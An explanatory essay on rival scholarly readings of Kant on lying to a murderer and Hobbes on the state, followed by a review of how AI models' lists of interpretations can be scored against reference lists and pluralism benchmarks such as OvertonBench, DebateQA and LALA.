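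The humanity formula rules out every lie, including this one. It forbids treating someone merely as a means, which is acting towards them in a way they could not possibly agree to. The victim of a lie cannot agree to it, because he does not know that anyone is lying to him. If he finds out and plays along, he is only pretending to be deceived. Because the formulas give opposite answers about this lie, Korsgaard concludes that Kant was wrong to think them equivalent.

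Critics have mainly attacked Korsgaard's claim that the universal law formula permits lying to the murderer. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that this formula forbids the lie too. Timmermann questions the assumption that the murderer is deceiving anyone. Writers had discussed the case for centuries before Constant and usually imagined an open pursuit. In a children's story of 1792, for example, a captain bursts in with his sword drawn and demands to know where his servant is. Timmermann adds that it would be strange if we could lie to a devious murderer but not to an honest one. Korsgaard concedes that her argument may fail if murderers announce what they want, so her result covers only the version in which the murderer hides his purpose.

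She also admits that her test would permit lying to a philanthropist who poses as a survey-taker to find people who deserve his money. Wood objects to the whole approach because the essay concerns duties of right, which he thinks rest on a different principle from the formulas in the *Groundwork*. Mahon argues in *Kant and the perfect duty to others not to lie* that Kant's arguments do not establish an exceptionless duty, partly because one of them does not rule out lying to people who have agreed to be told lies without knowing which statements will be false.

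### Objections and repairs

Korsgaard ends by proposing a two-level theory, in which the humanity formula describes how people should treat each other in a good world and special principles cover how to deal with evil. She doesn't attribute this theory to Kant, who on her account wanted people to act as if they already lived in the ideal world, whatever the consequences. A list of readings of Kant should therefore include her claim about the two formulas but not her two-level theory.

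Tamar Schapiro argued in 2003 that a Kantian may make an exception to a duty when other people's misconduct has turned the practice behind it into a sham. Wood finds this convincing and applies it to the murderer, but he says that Kant clearly rejected it for this case. Michael Cholbi's 2009 article "The Murderer at the Door: What Kant Should Have Said" proposes a Kantian position rather than interpreting Kant's own. Cholbi argues that Kantian principles could require a lie to save an innocent life.

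Constant takes Kant to hold an unconditional duty of truthfulness and objects that it would make society impossible, which is a criticism of Kant rather than an interpretation. Scholars often interpret and object in the same work, so a compiler has to separate the two. Timmermann, for example, traces the essay's argument about contracts to a 1750 pamphlet by the theologian Johann David Michaelis, which is a historical claim, but also criticizes the argument as "woefully inadequate".

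Varden extends Kant in another direction, to people who hid Jews from Nazi officers. Kant thought a legitimate state must protect everyone's freedom under law. Varden argues that the Nazi regime did the reverse, so its officers had no public authority and nobody owed them the truth. She bases this argument on the *Doctrine of Right* but says the argument goes beyond Kant's discussion of the murderer.

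### A reference list

| Reading | Defender and date | Text relied on | What it denies in its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every lie is an ethical wrong, without exception | *Kant on lying in extreme situations*, 2023; Timmermann, 2025 | *Doctrine of Virtue* | That Kant was exaggerating or had a lapse in old age |
| Kant's principles elsewhere allow a lie in an emergency | Paton, 1954; *Kant und das Recht der Lüge*, 2010 | Ethics lectures and other writings | That the essay follows from Kant's principles |
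| The essay forbids false declarations, which a murderer can rarely demand | Wood, 2011 | The essay, *Doctrine of Right*, lectures | That an ordinary lie to a murderer violates a duty of right |
| The lie wrongs humanity in general but not the murderer, and the essay tells courts how to treat it | Varden, 2010 | The essay, *Doctrine of Right* | That the essay applies the ethics of the *Groundwork* |
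| "Lie" has three senses, so the essay and the *Doctrine of Right* are consistent | Mahon, 2009 and 2012 | The essay, *Metaphysics of Morals* | That the two texts conflict |
| The universal law formula permits the lie and the humanity formula forbids it | Korsgaard, 1986 | *Groundwork* | That Kant's formulas always agree |
| The universal law formula forbids the lie as well | *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, after 1986 | *Groundwork* | The first half of Korsgaard's reading |

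This list is a draft. Some rows answer different questions, so Mahon, for instance, could accept the first row as well as his own. Mertens might need a separate row. The list also leans towards scholars who write in English, although Julius Ebbinghaus and Georg Geismann defended Kant's essay in German against both his critics and those who tried to rescue him.

Specialists make mistakes too. Wood suggests that Constant was responding to the example of the servant in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, but that book appeared in 1797, after Constant's pamphlet, which Wood himself dates to 1796.

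### Testing an answer against the list

Nobody appears to have published a model's answer to this question along with the model's name and the date. The following answer is constructed and is not a model's output:

Scholars interpret Kant on lying in three main ways. Strict interpreters hold that he forbade every lie, even to a murderer at the door. Flexible interpreters argue that he allowed lies that protect innocent people. Consequentialist interpreters argue that he opposed lying because it destroys social trust. Most scholars today favour the flexible interpretation.

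The three "main interpretations" are about two different questions. The first two are about which lies Kant forbade, and the third is about why he forbade them. Someone could hold that Kant banned every lie because lies destroy trust, a reading that is both strict and consequentialist.

The sentence "Strict interpreters hold that Kant forbade every lie" fairly states a real reading that has living defenders. Saying that Kant wanted people to help murderers would have been a strawman. The essayist Thomas De Quincey came close to that in the nineteenth century, when he wrote that Kant made it a duty to point out the victim's hiding place. Kant required a truthful answer only from someone who could not avoid answering. The sentence leaves out the distinction between ethics and right, so a reader would not learn that scholars disagree about which of them Kant's essay concerns. Placing the murderer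 at a door is a small mistake that the model would share with many scholars, since neither Constant nor Kant mentions a door.

**"Flexible interpreters argue that Kant allowed lies that protect innocent people."** The nearest match is the second row of the table. But "flexible interpreters" could also describe Wood, who thinks that most untruths told to murderers are not lies in the legal sense, and Korsgaard, who thinks that one of Kant's formulas permits the lie and another forbids it. These claims differ and rest on different texts. A reader might also include Cholbi and Schapiro, who argue about what a Kantian ought to say. Naming a scholar and a text would make clear which position the answer refers to.

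**"Consequentialist interpreters argue that Kant opposed lying because it destroys social trust."** None of the scholars on the list defends this. The idea probably seems plausible because Kant wrote that lies make declarations unbelievable and contracts worthless, and because he held liars responsible for the consequences of their lies. But Wood explains that Kant meant a system of rights cannot contain a permission to make false declarations, not that a single lie would damage anyone's trust. In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, Kant also says that a proof based on the harm lies do to others would establish a duty of benevolence rather than truthfulness.

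A further search found two possible defenders of this reading. John Stuart Mill claimed in *Utilitarianism* that Kant's tests show only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone acting immorally. David Cummiskey argued in *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996) that Kant's basic principles support a consequentialist morality, though Kant himself did not think so. But Mill was criticising Kant's arguments in general, and Cummiskey's book is closer to a rational reconstruction, so neither is an example of a scholar who reads Kant's ban on lying this way.

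Nobody seems to have counted whether most scholars today favour the flexible interpretation, as a model might claim. Many Kantian philosophers do think it is right to lie to the murderer, and a model could easily have picked up the claim from their work. But that is their own view about lying, and several of them admit that Kant disagreed.

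## What do scholars dispute about Hobbes on the state?

Thomas Hobbes devoted much of a long book, *Leviathan* (1651), to the state, whereas Kant's interpreters argue mainly over one short essay. Scholars who write about "Hobbes on the state" are often answering different questions, and a list of interpretations can easily merge those questions into one.

### The argument of *Leviathan*

Hobbes imagines life without government, which he calls the state of nature. Nobody is safe in it, because even the strongest person has to sleep. Everyone has a right to do whatever they judge necessary to survive, and no authority exists to settle disagreements. People have reason to strike first, and the result is a war of all against all.

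Hobbes argues that people can find a way out of the war by reason, through rules he calls laws of nature. Under these laws, people should seek peace when others will do the same, give up part of their right to everything, and keep their covenants, or binding agreements. They escape the war by making a covenant with each other to obey one ruler, the sovereign, who may be a single person or an assembly.

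In *Leviathan* Hobbes adds the idea of authorization. Each subject agrees to treat the sovereign's acts as his own, much as a shop owner answers for bargains made by a manager he appointed. A subject who accuses the sovereign of injustice therefore accuses himself. Hobbes also thinks that sovereign power must be unlimited, since any limit would need a judge to decide whether the sovereign had crossed it, and people would then fight over the judge. Yet he lets subjects keep the right to defend their own lives.

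Scholars dispute why subjects must obey, what the state is, and how far obedience goes. An answer to one usually leaves the others open. A. P. Martinich, for example, has argued that natural law binds as God's command, that the sovereign represents the subjects directly, and that Hobbes's principles contradict each other. A list that presented these as three rival readings would be misleading, because the same scholar has defended all three.

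### Why must subjects obey?

The covenant can't be the whole answer, because a promise binds only if there is already a reason to keep promises. For Hobbes that reason is a law of nature, so scholars dispute what makes the laws of nature binding.

Both sides quote the end of chapter 15, where Hobbes says that people call these rules laws "improperly". His reason is that they are only conclusions about what helps people survive, while a law is properly the command of someone with a right to rule. He adds that they are properly laws if we consider them as delivered in the word of God.

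A. E. Taylor built on the second half of the passage when he argued in 1938 that Hobbes had a strict theory of duty, rather like Kant's and separate from his account of human psychology, in which natural law binds as God's command. Howard Warrender developed this view in detail in *The Political Philosophy of Hobbes* (1957). On his reading, natural law already binds people in the state of nature, and the covenant only gives it something new to apply to. Danger can excuse people from a duty, but the duty does not come from their interest in staying safe.

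David Gauthier in 1969 and Jean Hampton in 1986 built on the first half, reading the laws of nature as advice about each person's own interest. Their best evidence is Hobbes's reply to "the Foole", who thinks it is sometimes reasonable to break a covenant for gain. Hobbes answers mainly that the covenant-breaker takes a bad risk, because he cannot count on other people's mistakes and nobody who knows what he did will want him as an ally. Gregory Kavka, whose 1986 book is usually grouped with theirs, proposed that people serve their interests best by following general rules. But he was openly building an improved "Hobbesian" theory, so a reference list should mark much of his book as rational reconstruction.

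The Taylor–Warrender reading does not easily explain why anyone must obey God. In chapter 31 Hobbes derives God's right to rule from irresistible power, which looks like another appeal to self-interest. He also classes atheists as God's enemies rather than his subjects, so it is unclear how God's commands could oblige them. A defender can reply that fear of God's power may only be people's motive for doing what they already have a duty to do. The self-interest reading also faces a difficulty, because Hobbes insists that a subject must keep his covenant even when he finds a safe and profitable chance to cheat. Self-interest can explain this duty only if such chances are never worth taking.

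Two later readings try to avoid this choice. In *The Two Gods of Leviathan* (1992), Martinich combines the halves of the passage. He argues that people use reason to work out the rules from what keeps them alive, and that God's command makes those rules laws. This reading assumes that Hobbes's Christianity was sincere, which other scholars doubt.

Sharon Lloyd's 2009 book on Hobbes's moral philosophy starts from his summary of the laws of nature, that we should not treat others as we would not have them treat us. In the 3:16 AM interview *Decriminalising Hobbes*, she explains that on her reading a moral judgement is justified only if the person making it will apply it to everyone. Someone who condemns other people's adultery therefore does wrong by cheating on a spouse, while someone who condemns nobody for it does not. By the same reasoning, people who would object if their neighbours obeyed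 the state only when they saw fit must give up that freedom themselves.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, scholars still disagree about whether Hobbes's laws of nature are rules of prudence, divine commands or moral rules of some other kind, although they all agree that the laws require people to submit to government. The religious readings seem to have less support. Dillon (2015), in a Duke University thesis, says the dominant interpretations ignore or downplay Hobbes's theology, but he was arguing against those interpretations and did not count how many scholars hold them.

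According to the encyclopedia, the dominant view was once that Hobbes based his moral theory on psychological egoism, the claim that people always act for their own benefit. That reading is now widely rejected, so a model that lists "Hobbes the egoist" as a leading current reading is out of date. Rejecting egoism doesn't rule out the self-interest reading of obligation, because people could care deeply about their children and still have no reason to obey the state except their own safety.

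### What kind of person is the state?

Hobbes says that the state makes laws, but also that without a sovereign it is "but a word". Skinner (1999), in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, asks how something so insubstantial can act. He finds the answer in chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes explains that we can attribute one person's actions, "Truly or by Fiction", to someone or something else.

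Skinner called the state a "purely artificial person", a term of his own, and denied that it was a fictitious one. An actor who plays Agamemnon acts for him only by fiction, but when an authorized overseer arranges repairs to a bridge, Skinner thought, the action truly counts as the bridge's. He grouped the state with the bridge. It cannot appoint a representative, but someone with suitable authority can appoint one for it.

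He still had to explain who has authority over the state before it exists. He proposed that the people who covenant have this authority because they create the state, and he compared them to a mother, who has dominion over her newborn child in Hobbes's state of nature.

In his reply, *What kind of person is Hobbes's state?* (2000), David Runciman argues that we can truly attribute a representative's action to the party represented only if that party authorized the representative. A bridge can't authorize anyone, so he considers its actions fictional, like the state's. The wording of chapter 16 supports him, because Hobbes gives a church, a hospital and a bridge as examples just after saying that few things cannot be represented "by Fiction". Skinner had been forced to call that phrase misleading.

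Skinner later changed his mind. By 2005 he was calling the state a person by fiction, and in the last chapter of his 2018 book, *Hobbes and the Concept of the State*, he describes the sovereign as representing the person "by Fiction" of the state. An answer that presents Skinner and Runciman as current rivals would be about twenty years out of date, even though the two articles it cited would be real. The mistake is easy to make because the 1999 article still has admirers. Shah, then an Oxford undergraduate, wrote in *Article Review* (2026) that it "stands the test of time".

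In *Leviathan Inc* (2021), Johan Olsthoorn rejects what he calls the prevailing view, that Hobbes's state is a person by fiction. He sees the state as a corporation made up of its members, which becomes one person because the same sovereign represents each of them. This requires no fiction, since each member can authorize a representative. In *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes's Definition of a Commonwealth* (2018), Simendić argues against both Skinner and Runciman that Hobbes compares the commonwealth to an artificial man but never to an artificial or fictitious person. Simendić thinks the commonwealth also includes the flesh-and-blood people who make it up.

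Hobbes says in chapter 16 that inanimate things cannot have representatives until there is some civil government. This is awkward for anyone who compares the state to a bridge, because there can be no civil government until the state has a representative. A defender of the comparison could call the state a special case, though Hobbes doesn't. Olsthoorn has to explain passages in which the sovereign bears the "person" of the whole people, in the singular, as if there were something to represent besides the individual subjects.

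Authorization also raises the question of whether subjects are to blame for the sovereign's acts. Skinner holds that they must take responsibility for what the sovereign does in their name. But the Stanford encyclopedia cites chapter 42, where Hobbes says that an act done only in obedience to the law belongs to the sovereign and not the subject. One way to reconcile the two claims is to deny that authorizing an act, in Hobbes's sense, makes a person morally responsible for it.

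### Does self-defence undermine the sovereign?

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a covenant not to defend oneself against force is void. Chapter 21 adds that subjects may refuse an order to kill or wound themselves, and that their duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect them. Bishop John Bramhall, a contemporary, called the book a "Rebell's Catechism".

Hampton made this old complaint more precise. If subjects keep the right to preserve themselves, each must judge when obedience puts their life at risk, because the sovereign may be the one threatening them. But Hobbes wanted an absolute sovereign because he thought private judgement on such questions leads to war. Hampton concluded that this problem makes Hobbes's justification of absolute sovereignty "invalid".

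Susanne Sreedhar replied in 2010 that Hobbes's account of covenants explains the exception. Martinich, reviewing her book *Hobbes on Resistance*, sets out the principles she uses:

- A covenant is valid only if the parties can reasonably expect each other to keep it.
- Nobody can transfer a right if doing so would defeat the covenant's purpose.
- People transfer only the rights that the purpose requires.

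People who join a state to stay alive can hardly be expected to let it kill them, and giving up self-defence would defeat their purpose in joining. On Sreedhar's reading, the sovereign is absolute in that he can command anything with impunity, but his subjects' duty to obey has limits. She extends their right to resist to some cases where their lives are not directly threatened, and even to rebellion.

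Martinich thinks this goes much too far. He argues that subjects keep a right to fight off immediate threats, but that rebellion requires them to judge distant dangers and organise with others, which they gave up the right to do. Hobbes does allow people who have already rebelled to go on defending themselves, and Sreedhar infers that the same reason could justify starting a rebellion. Martinich compares her to a driver who infers, from his right to keep going once he was in the intersection, that he had a right to run the red light. *Resisting the Scaffold* also defends a narrow right to resist, arguing that individuals may judge threats to their own safety but not the peace and security of the state.

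Martinich agrees with Hampton that Hobbes's principles entail a right to rebel. He thinks they also entail absolute sovereignty, because they contradict each other. He objects only to her calling the argument "invalid". An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and contradictory premises can never all be true. Hobbes's argument is therefore valid, but it proves nothing. Hampton's claim is about what Hobbes's principles commit him to, while Martinich's claim of a narrow right is about what Hobbes meant to allow, so a list of interpretations should not present the two as simple opposites.

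Scholars still disagree about this too. Mansell, in *Hobbesian resistance and the law of nature*, argues that recent reappraisals have not cleared Hobbes of the charge of contradiction. Lloyd and Sreedhar, in their Stanford encyclopedia entry, say it is unclear whether the charge can stand up to scrutiny, but they take a side in the dispute, so this is partly one side's opinion.

### Where do Strauss and Macpherson belong?

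Leo Strauss and C. B. Macpherson wrote two of the best-known books on Hobbes, and a model could easily add them to any of these disputes. They disagree mainly about where Hobbes got his picture of human beings. Strauss argued in 1936 that it came from a moral contrast between vanity and the fear of violent death, rather than from Hobbes's natural science. Macpherson argued in 1962 that the people in the state of nature are members of a seventeenth-century market society with the law taken away.

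First Things' *State of nature?* quotes a passage from Hobbes's earlier book *De Cive* that seems to support Macpherson's idea. Hobbes says that people who meet to trade care about their business and not about each other, and that those who meet to carry out some office form a "Market-friendship" with more jealousy than love. The historian Keith Thomas objected in 1965 that many of Hobbes's values, including his interest in honour, fit an aristocratic society better.

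Strauss is also part of the dispute about obligation, because he thought Hobbes started from a right, while Warrender thought Hobbes started from a duty. Macpherson's claim is mostly about where Hobbes's assumptions came from, and it is compatible with almost any reading of the state's personality or the right to resist.

According to the Stanford encyclopedia, scholars are also still debating why, in Hobbes's text, the state of nature leads to war. People may be too shortsighted to see that peace would serve them better. They may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would do better if nobody attacked. Or pride and other passions may overrule their judgement.

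### Absolutist or proto-liberal?

The following answer is constructed and is not a model's output:

Some scholars read Hobbes as an absolutist who gave the sovereign unlimited power, while others read him as a proto-liberal who based government on consent and individual rights.

Both descriptions have support in the text. Malcolm (2016), in *Thomas Hobbes*, counts absolutism and hostility to democracy among the illiberal elements in Hobbes. He also counts consent, natural rights and equality among the building blocks of liberal thought that Hobbes supplied. Malcolm accepts both lists, so they cannot by themselves be rival readings.

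Consent is an especially poor way to separate the two sides. Skinner shows that Parliament's supporters in the 1640s used consent to argue that the people could take power back from the king. Hobbes accepted that lawful government comes from consent, but he used this as a premise for absolutism. He argued that people who authorize a sovereign make the sovereign's acts their own, and so have no standing to resist him.

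The word "rights" in the constructed answer obscures a real disagreement among Hampton, Sreedhar and Martinich over how the right of self-defence affects the sovereign's power. Sreedhar would agree both that Hobbes's sovereign is absolute and that his subjects have important rights, so she would count as both an absolutist and a proto-liberal. The answer also omits the disputes over God's part in obligation and over whether the state is a fiction. Warrender and Gauthier could give the same answer to "absolutist or proto-liberal?" and still disagree about why anyone has to obey.

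### A reference list

The list below treats each question separately so that a checker compares readings only with their actual rivals. It is a draft based on English-language scholarship, and it leaves out the disputes about Hobbes's religion and the causes of war.

| Question | Reading | Defender and date | Text relied on | What it denies in its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why obey? | Natural law binds as God's command | Taylor, 1938; Warrender, 1957 | *Leviathan*, chapters 15 and 31 | That self-interest is the ground of duty |
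| | Reason supplies the rules and God's command makes them laws | Martinich, 1992 | Chapter 15 | That Hobbes's references to God are insincere or idle |
| | The laws of nature are rules of self-interest | Gauthier, 1969; Hampton, 1986; Kavka, 1986 (partly reconstruction) | Chapter 15, the reply to the Foole | That subjects have duties independent of their interests |
| | People must follow the judgements they apply to others | Lloyd, 2009 | Hobbes's summary of the laws of nature | That the laws of nature are only prudence or commands |
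| What is the state? | A purely artificial person, not a fictitious one | Skinner, 1999 (since abandoned) | Chapters 16 to 18 | That the state's acts are fictional |
| | A person by fiction | Runciman, 2000; Skinner, 2018 | Chapter 16, the bridge and the hospital | That the state's acts are truly its own |
| | A corporation whose members the sovereign represents one by one | Olsthoorn, 2021 | Hobbes's changing definitions of "person" | That representing the state requires a fiction |
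| | More than its legal person, because it includes the people | Simendić, 2018 | Hobbes's definition of a commonwealth | That the state is only an artificial or fictitious person |
| How far must subjects obey? | The right of self-defence defeats the case for absolute sovereignty | Hampton, 1986 | Chapters 14 and 21 | That Hobbes's theory is consistent |
| | The sovereign is absolute, but subjects keep broad rights to resist | Sreedhar, 2010 | Hobbes's account of covenants; chapter 21 | That limited obedience contradicts absolute sovereignty |
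| | Hobbes allows resistance only to immediate threats | Martinich, reviewing Sreedhar; *Resisting the Scaffold* | Chapters 27 and 29 | That Hobbes accepted a right to rebel |
| Where does his picture of people come from? | A moral contrast between vanity and fear of violent death | Strauss, 1936 | Hobbes's early writings; his account of the passions | That natural science is its basis |
| | Seventeenth-century market society | Macpherson, 1962 | Hobbes's account of competition and power | That it describes people in every society |

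## How can a model's list be scored, and has anyone done it?

With a reference list like those for Kant and Hobbes, a checker can put numbers on a model's answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey research on how models represent differences of opinion, and they give formulas for two basic scores:

Coverage = |M ∩ H| ÷ |H|

Validity = |M ∩ H| ÷ |M|

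H is the set of viewpoints that people support, M is the set that the model offers, and M ∩ H is the set of viewpoints in both. The vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. To score a list of readings, the checker uses the reference list as H.

Suppose the reference list has five readings and the answer has four, three of which are on the list. Coverage is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60, and validity is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. If the model adds four vague readings, such as "others stress the historical context", and a lenient checker accepts one of them as a match for a fourth reading on the list, coverage rises to 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80, but validity falls to 4 ÷ 8, or 0.50. If the model instead offers a single safe reading that is on the list, validity is 1.00 and coverage is 0.20.

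Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured a similar trade-off on creative tasks, including one that asks for unusual uses of a common object. They compared five open models' answers with people's answers, using software that estimates how close two texts are in meaning. On the object task, they raised the models' temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, from 0.3 to 1.0. The share of human answers that the models came close to rose from 0.21 to 0.50, while the share of the models' answers that resembled any human answer fell from 0.97 to 0.92. A second group of people scored 0.90 on that last measure, so about a tenth of their answers resembled none in the reference set. A genuine reading can be missing from a reference list in the same way.

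Both formulas also depend on what the checker counts as a match. The constructed answer about Kant on lying offered a strict, a flexible and a consequentialist interpretation, and the draft reference list had seven readings. If the checker accepts only the strict one, coverage is 1 ÷ 7 (0.14) and validity is 1 ÷ 3 (0.33). Accepting "flexible" as a match for Paton's reading doubles both scores. A more generous checker could also match "flexible" to Wood's and Korsgaard's readings, which would raise coverage to 4 ÷ 7 (0.57) and leave validity at 0.67. The simplest way to prevent this is to let each reading in the answer match at most one reading on the list. The checker also has to merge duplicates before counting, as Wu and Bodhwani point out.

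### Weight, names and conflict

Neither score takes account of how much support a reading has. A checker can do so with total variation distance, which Wu and Bodhwani recommend for comparing two sets of percentages. It adds up the differences between them and halves the total. The philosophers surveyed on Kant's appearances and things in themselves divided about 57 to 43 in favour of one world, leaving out those who gave some other answer. A model that calls them "evenly split" implies 50 to 50. Each figure is off by 7 points, so the model's error is half of 14, or about 7 points.

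That is a small error, and the claim may be correct for Kant specialists, since the survey probably included too few of them to tell. Most models also use words such as "most" or "a minority", so the checker has to decide in advance what range of percentages each word covers. For disputes where nobody has counted scholars' views, such as the one about Kant on lying, the checker can record only that there is no evidence for saying "most scholars".

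The distance can also be small when a model leaves out an answer entirely. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three answers in the proportions 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The distance is only 10 points, although the model has missed one of the three answers. A checker should therefore report coverage alongside distance.

To score attribution, the checker can count how many of the scholars named in an answer defend the reading credited to them. An answer that names nobody, like the constructed Kant answer, can't get a name wrong, so the checker should also report how many readings have a name attached.

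Finally, the checker should ask whether one person could accept both readings in each pair. Of the three pairs in the Kant answer, only the strict and flexible readings conflict. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) uses arguments from Reddit to test models on related skills: counting distinct opinions, matching comments to opinions and checking their polarity (for or against). Sorting readings is harder than sorting opinions into for and against, because scholars on the same side can still contradict each other, as Allison and Allais do.

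### Benchmarks built on opinions and web pages

The nearest large-scale tests score models on contested public questions. One of them, OvertonBench, is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as reasonable. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues built it for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025). They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant wrote a sentence or two in answer to three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and family life, voted on other people's answers, and rated how well eight models' replies represented their own view.

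The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar opinions. They counted a group's view as covered if its members gave a model's reply an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, covered between 35 and 41 per cent of the views on average. The pooled replies of all eight still left about 31 per cent of the views uncovered.

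A second version of the score gives larger groups more weight. The researchers found six views on the gun-control question, and a reply that covered only the most popular one (61 per cent of participants) and a mixed position (5 per cent) would score 0.33 on the first version and 0.66 on the second. Seven of the eight models scored lower on the weighted version than an imaginary model that satisfied only the largest group on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may disagree more about whether a reply represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. So a low score does not always mean that the model left a view out.

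The score also depends on what "represents" means. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models for coverage, uses an automated judge in place of human raters. It changed the judge's instructions so that a reply gets credit for including a person's view among others, even if the rest of the reply disagrees with that person. This rule is better for a list of readings, which has to include rival views. Neither version of the instructions penalizes a reply for including a view that nobody holds.

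Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DEBATEQA*, score answers against viewpoints taken from web documents. They gathered 2,941 debatable questions and found three to five documents for each on domains they considered trustworthy, such as .gov and .edu. GPT-4 extracted the viewpoints and wrote an explanation of each, and human annotators removed 767 that they judged substandard. To score a model's answer, the researchers give it to a small language model and measure how well that model then predicts the text of each viewpoint. Better prediction suggests that the answer contained the viewpoint.

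They tested 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o had the best score for range of viewpoints (3.07, where lower is better), and the smallest model, Qwen2 0.5B, had the worst (6.56). The scores measure surprise, so they can't be converted into a share of viewpoints covered. The ranking also closely follows answer length. The five best models wrote the five longest answers, averaging 381 to 434 tokens, while the worst averaged 72. Longer answers have room for more viewpoints, including unsupported ones, which the score does not penalise.

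A separate DebateQA score measures whether an answer acknowledges that the question is debatable. Most models did well, scoring between 72 and 95 per cent under one of the two judges. But *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, a public database, and found that none reliably acknowledged the dispute. The types of question may explain the difference. "What did Kant mean by a thing in itself?" sounds like a request for a fact, so a model might treat it more like a Wikidata claim than a topic for debate.

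PluralEval compares a model's answers with the opinions found in about 1,200 Reddit threads. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, split people's comments into single claims, group the claims that express the same opinion, and check which groups a model's answer covers. They found that models covered fewer opinions when the user revealed a belief. A student who says Kant was obviously right might therefore get a narrower list of readings, though PluralEval did not test scholarly questions. Reviewers asked for human checks of the automated matching, and the researchers replied that they had run them and their findings held up.

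Book reviews are closer to interpretation. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares reviews written by models with reviews by ordinary readers. When told to write as a series of different people, Gemini 2.5 raised 98 per cent of the readers' topics. But all the models covered considerably fewer of the readers' perspectives than of their topics. Similarly, an answer about Kant on lying could mention the murderer, contracts and the duty to oneself without offering any interpretation of how they fit together.

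### Why these standards cannot replace scholarship

Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose questions that need no specialist knowledge. Few adults have an opinion about things in themselves, so a survey on Kant would collect many guesses, and a popular guess could be counted as a "view" that no scholar defends. The survey would also miss readings with few supporters. In OvertonBench, 1,208 people answered three questions each, so each question had only about 60 participants, and a view held by 5 per cent of them belonged to about three people.

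Web pages are a better source, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the pages they used probably favour mainstream positions with institutional backing. A few pages on Kant might give the usual labels, one world and two worlds, without mentioning that Allison and Allais disagree. Models also learn from the web, so a model could leave out the same disagreement and still score well.

Viewpoints taken from documents are not always rivals either. One question in DebateQA is whether birth order influences personality. The first viewpoint is that birth order has no meaningful effect on the five broad traits psychologists usually measure, the second is that firstborns score higher on intelligence, and the third is that birth order has no effect on four of those five traits. A person could easily accept all three. The third largely repeats the first, so the two would probably be one entry on a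 reference list of readings.

The methods in these benchmarks are therefore more useful here than the scores. A coverage score of about 0.4 on public opinion is a poor estimate of how well models would cover the rival interpretations of Kant. They could do better on Kant because encyclopedias have already sorted his interpreters into camps, or worse because the differences are more technical.

### What humanities benchmarks test

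Some benchmarks do use scholars to set the standard. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProHist-Bench, a set of 400 questions about the examinations that selected officials in imperial China. Historians wrote the questions, the reference answers and 10,891 marking criteria. On the three tasks that involve explaining terms, facts and historical arguments, none of the 18 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored above 30 out of 100, and most scored below 20.

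One type of criterion, "viewpoint integration", comes close to what a list of readings requires, but it accounts for only 97 of the criteria, or 0.89 per cent. Most models met between 2 and 12 per cent of these, and the best met 23 per cent. Gao and colleagues describe this category as bringing scholarly perspectives together, but they interpret the low scores as a failure to resolve conflicts between historical records. Those are different skills, since a model could describe two historians' views accurately without being able to decide which record to trust. Gao and colleagues also discarded questions that were too contested for stable marking criteria. That makes sense for a test with right answers, but it removes many of the questions on which a list of readings would be most useful.

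*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 236 language and literature questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. Human assessors gave the models an average of 35.1 per cent on literary analysis. Claude Fable 5 had the highest overall score, at 72.3 per cent.

Each LALA question has one ideal answer, written by the person who set the question. One question asks how a speech shows Othello's jealous suspicions of his wife, and the ideal answer explains that he has none yet. A single answer works there because the question contains a mistake. When several interpretations were reasonable, the assessors still judged whether a response made the points that the question's author considered necessary, so a model could defend another scholar's reading well and lose marks.

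Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen try to avoid this problem in *From annotation to reasoning*, a proposal published in September 2026. They want experts to judge separately whether an interpretation contains errors such as invented evidence, how well the evidence supports it, and how plausible it is. The evaluation would keep each expert's verdict rather than only the majority's.

Hershcovich and colleagues take their example from a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen, in which the narrator compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the "new Jerusalem". One critic might connect the image with her approaching death, and another with the comedy of her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects the city. Both interpretations can be right at once, so experts should grade each separately. Where interpretations exclude each other, experts would divide their confidence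 between them. Both methods would suit readings of Kant and Hobbes, but the researchers have not yet tested whether experts can apply them reliably.

### Can a model do the marking?

Most of these projects use a language model as a judge, because people take too long to mark thousands of answers. The researchers checked their judges against human markers in different ways, so the figures below are not directly comparable. In each case, 1 means perfect agreement.

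| Benchmark | Judge | What the researchers compared | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OvertonBench (Poole-Dayan and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Order of scores | 0.88 |
| DebateQA, range of viewpoints (Xu and colleagues) | GPT-2 | Order of 500 answers from five models | 0.83 |
| ProHist-Bench (Gao and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1 | Scores on 50 sampled questions | 0.77 |
| LALA (Foster and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Order of the 17 models | 0.99 |

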